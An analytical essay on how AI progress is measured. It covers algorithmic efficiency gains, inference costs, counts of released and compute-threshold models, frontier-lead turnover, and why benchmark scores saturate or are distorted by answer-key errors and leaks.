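Multiplying compute by efficiency makes sense only if the two are independent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that they aren't. They tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the roughly 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even with generous allowances for factors they could not test, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

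They then compared LSTMs, the standard design for language before 2017, with transformers, which have since replaced them, at several sizes. To reach an easy level of accuracy, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. To reach a harder level, which took more compute, it needed only 1/29. The transformer's efficiency gain therefore grew with scale.

This pattern, extended to the compute budgets of 2023, explains most of the missing progress. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training data, contributes a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else contributes 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year, and the first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

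Measured efficiency can keep rising even if nobody invents anything, depending on the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps the same modern design and trains it with more compute each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows exponentially, by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. But its efficiency doesn't grow at all relative to a standard transformer, because it is twice as efficient as the transformer at every scale.

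If this is right, a slowdown in compute would also slow efficiency growth, making the earlier example of 3x compute growth with 6x efficiency growth much less likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. With compute fixed at 10 units, capability in that model rises to 100 and stays there, however good the algorithms become. But another possible explanation for the historical pattern is that developers found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. On a fixed budget, they might have found different ones.

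The experiments are also small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about 2023 rest on extending the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* provides some independent support. It estimates a gain of 10–50x from the transformer at large scale and much smaller gains from some other inventions. However, Epoch AI points out that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but no study has measured how much the gains from better data depend on scale.

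### Paying for better answers

A finished model can use extra compute to reason for longer, check its work with tools, or try a problem several times and submit the best attempt. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that using about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%.

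A chart of best scores over time doesn't distinguish that kind of gain from an improvement in the model. If a developer tests a model on a small budget one year and a similar model on a budget 100 times larger the next, the best score can rise by 60 points with almost no change in the technology. The chart accurately shows what AI can do at any price, but it is misleading as a measure of what AI can do for the same money.

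This also affects the estimates of training efficiency. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so models that use more inference compute appear to need less training. In the Qwen comparison, for example, the newer model used a tenth of the older one's training compute but was more expensive to run, because it cost about the same per token and used many more tokens.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a large dataset of benchmark running costs. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. This year's best models cost more to run than last year's did when new because they are larger and write longer answers, even though last year's best performance has become much cheaper to match.

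Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and part from competition between providers. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left efficiency growth of about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their more precise figure of 3.22x (90% interval 1.54–6.75x) for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It gives this estimate half the weight in a pool of four, on the grounds that inference efficiency is the ideal thing to measure.

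Some published price declines are much steeper. Scher found that the price per token at a given score fell about 82-fold a year. But price per token leaves out the number of tokens used, which reasoning models increase, so the cost of completing the whole test is a better measure of pace.

### Was the speed-up a one-time ramp?

Reasoning models made rapid gains from late 2024 by using much more reinforcement learning and inference compute. Developers had previously spent little of their budgets on either, so the rapid gains may be a one-time effect of scaling them up, which will end once the new methods cost as much as the old ones. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, makes the most developed case for this view and expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

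The low starting point matters because a tiny share of training compute can grow enormously before the total changes much. Reasoning training made up only about 15% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, so ten times as much of it would have raised the total by a factor of about 2.4, and a hundred times as much by a factor of 16. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat that increase at so little added cost, because another millionfold increase would make the whole training run about a million times more expensive.

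Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it by 60 points. Matching the gain from inference would take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers have to spend more on inference to benefit from it. Training is a single cost that a developer can spread over all its customers, but inference adds a cost every time the model does a task.

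In its reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this, including the claim that reinforcement learning helps largely through longer outputs, but disputes how long the burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5–10x a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

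The reply also questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's chart had only a few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from its compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the budget. In another experiment, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Ord's estimate may therefore reflect an immature method rather than a lasting limit.

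Epoch AI is less certain that prices will keep falling so quickly. Models may need a minimum size to do complex work, and heavily distilled ones seem to break down more easily in unfamiliar situations. They also tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, so the measured price declines may overstate the real ones.

A higher inference bill isn't always a sign of inefficiency. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is bigger. If a model moves from one-hour jobs to ten-hour jobs and its cost per job rises tenfold, its cost per hour of work hasn't changed. It concludes that most recent progress probably hasn't come from unsustainable increases in inference spending.

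Falling prices address only part of Ord's argument. They soon make an expensive capability affordable, but they don't show that the frontier can keep moving at the same speed without ever higher spending. The range that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found is consistent with both views. If the cost of running frontier models rises 3x a year, a test that costs $100 today will cost $2,700 in three years, which customers might well pay for valuable work. At 18x a year it would cost over $580,000, and developers would have to stop increasing inference spending at that rate long before then. In that case the best scores would rise more slowly, even while cheaper models kept catching up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a similar split, in which a shortage of computing capacity makes frontier models more expensive while most users move to smaller models that quickly match today's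 best.

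## Counting models: public hubs, curated databases and release frequency

People also judge the pace of AI development by the number of models released, partly because those figures are public and large. The best-known count is of models on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can share them. It passed 3 million in 2026. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. The first total is about 90,000 times the second because the two have different rules for what to include, and those rules also affect how fast each total grows.

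### What counts as a model on the Hub

The Hub consists of repositories, which are version-controlled folders of files that users upload. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it held over 3 million models in early December 2026. Some repositories contain a new model from a major developer. Many others contain a fine-tuned version of an existing model, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves. Users also upload quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. The total includes duplicates and tests that nobody else will use.

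*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes the people who adapt and repackage models as a new layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the users. These intermediaries produce far more entries than the developers do. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open Qwen models and that they have over 300,000 derivatives, or roughly 650 for each original (Fortune, 2026).

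Hugging Face's own figure is lower. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, the company counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 82,506 of Google's and about 58,000 of Meta's. Together these make up roughly a tenth of all repositories, and since they cover only three companies' models, derivatives as a whole make up at least that share. Many derivatives involve no new training. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of the same report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team published only 54 of those.

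### Did the Hub's growth accelerate?

AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) makes the strongest claim of acceleration. It reports that the Hub took over 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022 to reach its first million models, and 335 days to add the second million.

The usual date for the first million, September 2024, looks about right, and adding 335 days puts the second million in late August 2025. Counting 1,000 days from March 2022 would instead put the first million in late November 2024 at the earliest and the second in late October 2025 or later. Those later dates are hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's count of 2.43 million for January 2026, because users would have had to add about 200,000 repositories a month in between, more than twice the rate before or after. AI World also says that the second million took roughly 65% less time than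 the first, which implies about 957 days for the first, not over 1,000.

The later counts come from Hugging Face's August report, and theCUBE Research gives the same figures. The table dates the January and August counts to the start of those months.

| Date | Public model repositories | Added per month since previous row | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Tracking starts | | |
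| Late September 2024 | 1 million | 32,000 | |
| Late August 2025 | 2 million | 91,000 | 113% |
| January 2026 | 2.43 million | 103,000 | 75% |
| August 2026 | 2.96 million | 76,000 | 40% |

The Hub's growth accelerated in absolute terms up to 2025, when users were adding about three times as many repositories a month as before. The evidence for acceleration in percentage terms is much weaker. If the Hub started with about 140,000 models, a constant doubling time of 335 days would match the time it took to reach each million. If it started with fewer, its percentage growth was already slowing.

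Percentage growth has clearly slowed since then. The Hub's third million took about a year, slightly longer than the 335 days for the second, and increased the total by 50% instead of 100%. Its doubling time has lengthened from 11 months to about two years. It is less certain that monthly additions have also fallen. If Hugging Face took its January count at the end of the month, the last two rates in the table would be about the same. Either way, anyone using the number of repositories to measure AI progress would have to conclude that progress stopped accelerating in late 2025.

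### Who uses all these models

Most of them get little use. In the August report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) had reported in March that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. Even if every repository added since January had stayed below 200, that share would have risen only to about 59%, so the two reports must define downloads or models differently. Downloads are highly concentrated in both reports. In the March report, the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

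The most downloaded models are also old. No model published in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Some of these downloads come from automated systems that download the same small model repeatedly, so download counts aren't a clean measure of use either.

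How much model sizes have grown depends on which average is used. According to Hugging Face, the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, about 25-fold, while the median rose from 326 million to 406 million, or about 25%. Very large models made up a small share of downloads but pulled up the mean, while the size of the typical download changed little. By August 2026, models with under 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%.

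Researchers tracking the technology therefore begin by excluding most models on the Hub. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks selected open language models, because small specialised models can dominate the totals while having minimal effect on technical progress. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), an apparently machine-compiled list, includes just 15 notable releases on the Hub over 29 days in June and July 2026. At that year's average rate, users would have added over 70,000 repositories in the same period.

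The total is more useful as a measure of participation. The Hub had 13 million users in 2025, and the share of downloads going to models by independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39%. Some large companies also joined, including Baidu, which published nothing on the Hub in 2024 and over 100 repositories in 2025. AI World attributes much of the growth to small fine-tuned models, which let people contribute without the budget to train a model from scratch. This experimentation may also speed up the technology, as AI World suggests, but the total can't show whether it does, because it counts an important discovery and an unused copy equally.

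### Selected models and missing ones

Epoch AI's database leaves out most of these models because it includes only notable ones. A model can qualify through record scores, citations, historical importance, wide use or a training cost of over $1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an automated search looks for new models every week. Staff usually add major models within two weeks of release but add others only during periodic literature reviews.

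Counts for the most recent years look low because a model that qualifies through its citations can take years to collect 1,000 of them. Later additions keep raising the totals for earlier years. Many charts also leave out models without a compute estimate. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database had 70 notable base models for 2023 but compute figures for only 44. The number with compute figures had also fallen slightly since 2021, which could mean that developers were publishing fewer notable models or that some had not yet been added to the database.

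That uncertainty affects projections of the trend. Growth of 18% a year, the average since 2010, would give 162 notable models with compute estimates in 2030. Epoch AI also tried a straight line that adds three or four models a year, which fits the data slightly better and gives 68. If the fall since 2021 is entirely due to reporting lag, growth is 25% a year and the projection rises to 310. The data are therefore consistent with both steady increases and rapid exponential growth.

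Definitions change too. In April 2025 Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one in the top 5 by training compute when it was released. By September it had widened this to the top 10. The number of frontier models therefore rose between copies of the data from those two dates partly because the definition had changed.

### The 10^25 FLOP list

The most closely watched threshold is 10^25 FLOP, because the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above it. To find models above the threshold, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware to train one, models with high benchmark scores, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It listed 33, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out.

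Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch AI calls high-precision compute estimates, while ten have speculative ones. A calculation from its developer's statements puts Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but Epoch AI included it because it outperformed Inflection-2, an earlier model that had reached the threshold. The list is also somewhat inconsistent about what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI says it doesn't count different releases built on the same large model, but it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately while describing them as probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o, which is also on the list.

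As of November 2026, the list still ended with models from mid-2025. A later table from Epoch AI includes speculative estimates above the threshold for at least three more models: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It lacks compute figures for most of the leading American models released since then. In 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP. If that rate had continued, the total would have been around 67 by November 2026, but there is no published count to check this against.

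### Why a fixed threshold makes the count climb

Suppose developers release ten models every year. The second largest uses half as much compute as the largest, the third a quarter as much, and so on. Compute for the whole group grows 4x a year, and the largest model reaches the threshold in year 1.

| Year | Largest model, relative to threshold | New models at or above threshold | Running total | New models within 10x of the largest |
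|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 256 | 9 | 25 | 4 |

The running total grows by more each year, even though developers release the same number of models annually and compute grows at a constant rate. The extra models come from smaller developers and cheaper projects reaching a scale that only the leader once reached. The annual count would keep rising even if compute growth slowed from 4x to 2x after year 3, from five models above the threshold that year to six in year 4 and seven in year 5.

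Under a heading about an accelerating pace of releases, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reports that the number of models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute rose from 2 in 2017 to 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. This correctly describes how many developers could work at this scale. But 10^23 FLOP was below GPT-3's training compute in 2020 and less than a hundredth of GPT-4's in 2023, so by 2024 most of the new entries were far behind the frontier.

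The trend in the number of large models depends on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the largest model. In Epoch AI's notable models data, the number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023. The number of new models within a factor of 10 of the largest to date in training compute rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. This fall doesn't mean that progress slowed, because the count also drops when one developer trains a much larger model than anyone else and many rivals' models no longer fall within the range.

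### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which also forecasts both kinds of count. The paper assumes that compute for all AI work grows by about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of the historical rate, 6.3x, and a 3.4x estimate from a forecast of chip supply and use, with three times as much weight on the lower rate. The paper assigns 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release.

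Kumar and Manning then divide that training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest used about 90% of it, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size used 8.6%. They found a similar pattern in every year since 2017 and assume that it will continue. They also assume that the largest model usually uses between 5% and 50% of the year's total. Their program draws models at random within each size range until it has used up the compute for that range, and repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

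| End of year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New that year within 10x of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning describe the growth in the number of models above the fixed thresholds as accelerating, which is true in absolute terms. The median total above 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 models in the first year, then by 32, 40 and 48. But it grows by a factor of 1.96 in the first year and only 1.41 in the last, so its doubling time lengthens throughout, as they acknowledge. Series B in the first section shows the same pattern.

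The number of models close to the largest one stays almost flat, but that follows fairly directly from the assumptions. In the median case, the largest model takes about 16% of the year's training compute, so the total is 6.3 times as much as the largest run. Models within a factor of 10 of it share 90% of that, or 5.7 times the largest run. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average 0.39 times the largest, which gives about 15 models. Nothing in this calculation depends on the year or on how fast compute grows. (The 2024 figure is higher because Kumar and Manning set that year's largest model to match GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.)

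They check the forecast by running it on 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contain all the observed counts. They consider this strong evidence that the intervals for future years will hold, but it is weaker than they suggest because they had already used data from 2017 to 2023 to set the assumptions. They left 2024 data out of the fit because it was probably incomplete, and the forecast of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year was close to Epoch AI's count of 24. This check was not fully independent either, because they had taken the size of the largest model from the data.

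The forecasts for later years are harder to check. Epoch AI's published estimates put only three models above 10^26 FLOP in 2025 (Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), compared with a median forecast of seven. Three is at the bottom of the forecast's range, but the count may be low only because other developers kept their figures secret. If models above 10^25 FLOP kept appearing at the 2024 rate, there would be about 70 by the end of 2026, close to the median forecast of 77.

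Epoch AI's own projection, which starts from the largest run and the number of notable models per year, gives a similar median of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. In its pessimistic scenario, AI progress disappoints, investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are complete, and only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still rises from about 10 in 2027 to 61 in 2030. That increase would be misleading as evidence about the pace of progress, though it matters, whatever its cause, to a regulator who has to supervise all of these models.

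### How often the lead changes

A third way of counting includes only models that set a new record. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for language models, estimated from many benchmarks. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. The longest lead among them was 98 days, for o1, and the median was about seven weeks. The headline of The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* contrasts that year with barely seven weeks for today's top models.

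Shorter leads could mean that models are improving faster, but they could also mean that more developers are competing. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and their models improve at the same steady rate. If the releases are evenly spaced, the lead changes ten times a year and each model stays on top for about five weeks. If four of the developers go out of business, the remaining one's models still improve at the same rate, but each now leads for six months.

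The size of the steps also varies widely. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 0.48 points higher. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.4 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, which had come out seven weeks earlier. Each counts as one change of leader. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 147 to 156, so the 0.48-point difference could easily be noise. Epoch AI says several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

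Epoch AI periodically recalculates the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models, which can shift old scores slightly and has erased one change of leader. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.29 points to Claude Fable 5's 161.00.

Developers also have commercial reasons to release often. Interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, which considers frequent updates critical for staying relevant. Judging by version numbers, developers of closed models seem to update often too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by mid-November Epoch AI was publishing tests of Fable 5.2.

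More frequent releases do give users a real, one-time gain. In the earlier example, a developer's best model improves by 12 points a year. With yearly releases, the public version starts up to date and falls 12 points behind before the next release, so it is 6 points behind on average. With monthly releases, it is only half a point behind on average. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore gives users an extra 5.5 points on average, nearly half a year's progress. On a chart of public models, this could look like acceleration for a while, but the models then improve by 12 points a year as before.

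The change in the top score avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on how many models came out between the two being compared. The highest ECI score rose by 11.3 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

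## Why scores on a single benchmark flatten

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve because they can't exceed 100%. They rise slowly near the bottom, fast enough in the middle to look like a breakthrough, and slowly again near the top. This can happen even while ability grows at a constant rate.

### Steady ability, uneven scores

In its simplest form, the logistic curve that relates ability to score is:

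score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals the difficulty of the test, it answers half the questions correctly. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 0, the best model at launch has an ability of −3, and ability then rises by one unit every six months.

| Years since launch | Ability | Score | Gain over the half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 0.5 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
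| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2.5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

Someone who saw only the scores would think progress sped up sharply in the first 18 months and had nearly stopped by the end of the third year.

Rearranging the formula undoes this distortion:

ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It turns the seven scores back into equal steps, so on this scale a move from 88% to 95% is as large as a move from 50% to 73%. This makes sense because going from 88% to 95% cuts wrong answers by more than half, from 12% to 5%.

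The correction works only if the tasks are about equally hard. Suppose half of them have a difficulty of 0 and the other half a difficulty of 8. As ability rises steadily from 2 to 6 over two years, the score goes 44%, 48%, 50%, 52%, 56%, so it seems to plateau around 50%. On the original test, a four-unit rise in ability raised the score from 12% to 88%. A combined index can help by using tests of many difficulties.

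MMLU is a well-known case of saturation, where the best models score so close to a test's ceiling that the test no longer separates them. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. GPT-4 was about 7 points below that ceiling and GPT-4.1 about 3, so a gain of less than 4 points roughly halved the number of error-free questions that the best models got wrong.

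### Four benchmarks since launch

| Benchmark | Around launch | Later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 38% (March 2026) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (early 2025) | 54% (December 2025) | 91% (December 2026, contest entry) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (March 2026) | 30% (July 2026) | 81% (December 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | | 44.7% (April 2026) |

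FrontierMath Tier 4 originally had 50 research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI kept 48 of them private for testing. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, one problem ahead of the next model, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. By then the set had shrunk to 41 private problems, so 98% presumably means 40 correct answers, or 97.6%.

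ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. No AI system scored above 5% in early 2025. A table from IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% by December, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1. The winner of that year's public contest, whose entries have to run offline, scored 24%. The best score at about that time was therefore 24% or 54%, depending on the rules.

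A year later, the winning contest score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same score and confirms that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Scores in this contest series can't rise that much again, so next year's gain will look small whatever happens to the technology.

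*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that replaces the puzzles with small games, without telling the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and later levels carry more weight. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then improved on many other benchmarks, but they scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. A test this hard can't measure ordinary progress while models still score near zero.

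Once they did, scores rose very quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and Astra 62.7% in September. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% in December. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability. It had expected models to solve games at first with many more actions than people need, but models that understand a game's mechanics generally play it about as efficiently as people do. A small improvement in understanding can therefore raise the score for a game from almost nothing to nearly full marks, so scores could jump even without a step change in capability.

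Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law, have risen much more slowly than scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. Lee reports a rise from 13.4% for o3-mini to 44.7% for Gemini 3.1 in a little over a year, or about 1.7 units on the log-odds scale. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose by about 6.4 units in 14 months. A claim about pace therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. But a unit on one test need not equal a unit on another, so these figures don't show that mathematical ability improved almost four times as much as general knowledge.

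### Do shorter-lived benchmarks show acceleration?

Scores on MMLU rose from 44% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 6% to 98% in 14 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 81% in about nine months. If benchmarks are saturating sooner, models may be improving faster.

Designers choose how hard a test is at launch, so they could make a benchmark last longer or shorter without any change in the pace of AI progress. In the logistic example, with ability rising at the same steady pace, the top score takes about 2.2 years to reach 95% if it starts at 20%, and 3.8 years if it starts at 1%.

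However, scores on the newer tests started lower than on MMLU and still neared the maximum sooner, even though a lower start should have delayed this. This is some evidence that progress was faster, at least in mathematics and abstract puzzles, but there are other explanations. MMLU covers many subjects at different levels of difficulty, so scores on it rise gradually. When a test's tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level. Developers may also work harder on a well-known test, which raises scores on it faster than general ability improves.

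Comparing how long benchmarks last can also mislead if only finished ones are counted. Suppose researchers launch three benchmarks every year, which last one, two and four years. By the end of 2026, all three from 2020 have finished, and their average life was 2.3 years. Only the one-year benchmark from 2025 has finished, so the average for that year is one year. Benchmark lives seem to have more than halved even though nothing has changed. A fair comparison has to include the benchmarks that are still running, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

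Designers can also build a new, harder benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 open problems on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems (3%), though its score on Tier 4 was nearly perfect. A chart of Tier 4 scores would show a plateau from September 2026, while a chart of Erdős scores would start near zero and might rise sharply later.

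A better indicator than a test's lifetime would be how fast the log-odds increase as scores rise from, say, 20% to 80% on several tests with similar ranges of difficulty. But few benchmarks have enough comparable results in that range. On ARC-AGI-3 in its standard set-up, the record score crossed the whole range in a few months, between one generation of models and the next.

### Errors that hold scores down

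Wrong answer keys can create a false plateau, because a model that gives the right answer gets no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to those 19 problems had all been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and the best models' scores would have levelled off there.

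In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from repeated runs that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that more attempts would not help much. Some of the problems the models could not solve were probably faulty.

The correction also affects how fast Tier 4 scores seem to have risen. If models had solved none of the faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would all have come from the roughly 30 sound ones, making its score 60% instead of 38%. The table shows how much the best score rose per half-year on the log-odds scale, with and without that adjustment.

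| Period | Published scores | Earlier scores adjusted for faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 1.7 units | 2.0 units |
| March to September 2026 | 4.2 units | 3.3 units |

The published scores suggest that progress became 2.5 times as fast, while the adjusted ones suggest about 1.7 times. Even the lower estimate depends on a single problem, since one more wrong answer from Astra would reduce the last figure from 3.3 to 2.6. So progress on this test may well have sped up, but the size of the change is very uncertain. Comparing all the models on the corrected problems would be much better than adjusting the old scores.

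Smaller errors have the same effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that two problems were found to have faults in January 2026, one in its grading program and one in its wording. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right after they were fixed. On a 48-problem test, two problems are worth about 4 percentage points, or about a third of GPT-5 Pro's record score of 13%.

Technical failures during testing can also hold scores down. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to mark those wrong. The model scored 2%, but it would have scored 19%, three times the record at the time, if it had solved all eight. That is unlikely, but the published 2-point margin of error doesn't account for the possibility.

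Limits on computation matter more as models write longer answers. Epoch AI raised the number of tokens it allowed per problem tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. Under the old limit, a model could have become better at long calculations without scoring higher. Epoch AI then reran some recent models, which keeps the effect of the larger limit from being mistaken for a sudden improvement in the next release.

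### Leaks and lenient tests

Suppose a model would answer half the questions on a test correctly without having seen them, but the answers to 40% of them have leaked into its training data. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 70%, which is 20 points too high. After that, improvements in ability can raise its score only on the remaining 60% of the questions, so the leak also makes later progress look slower than it is.

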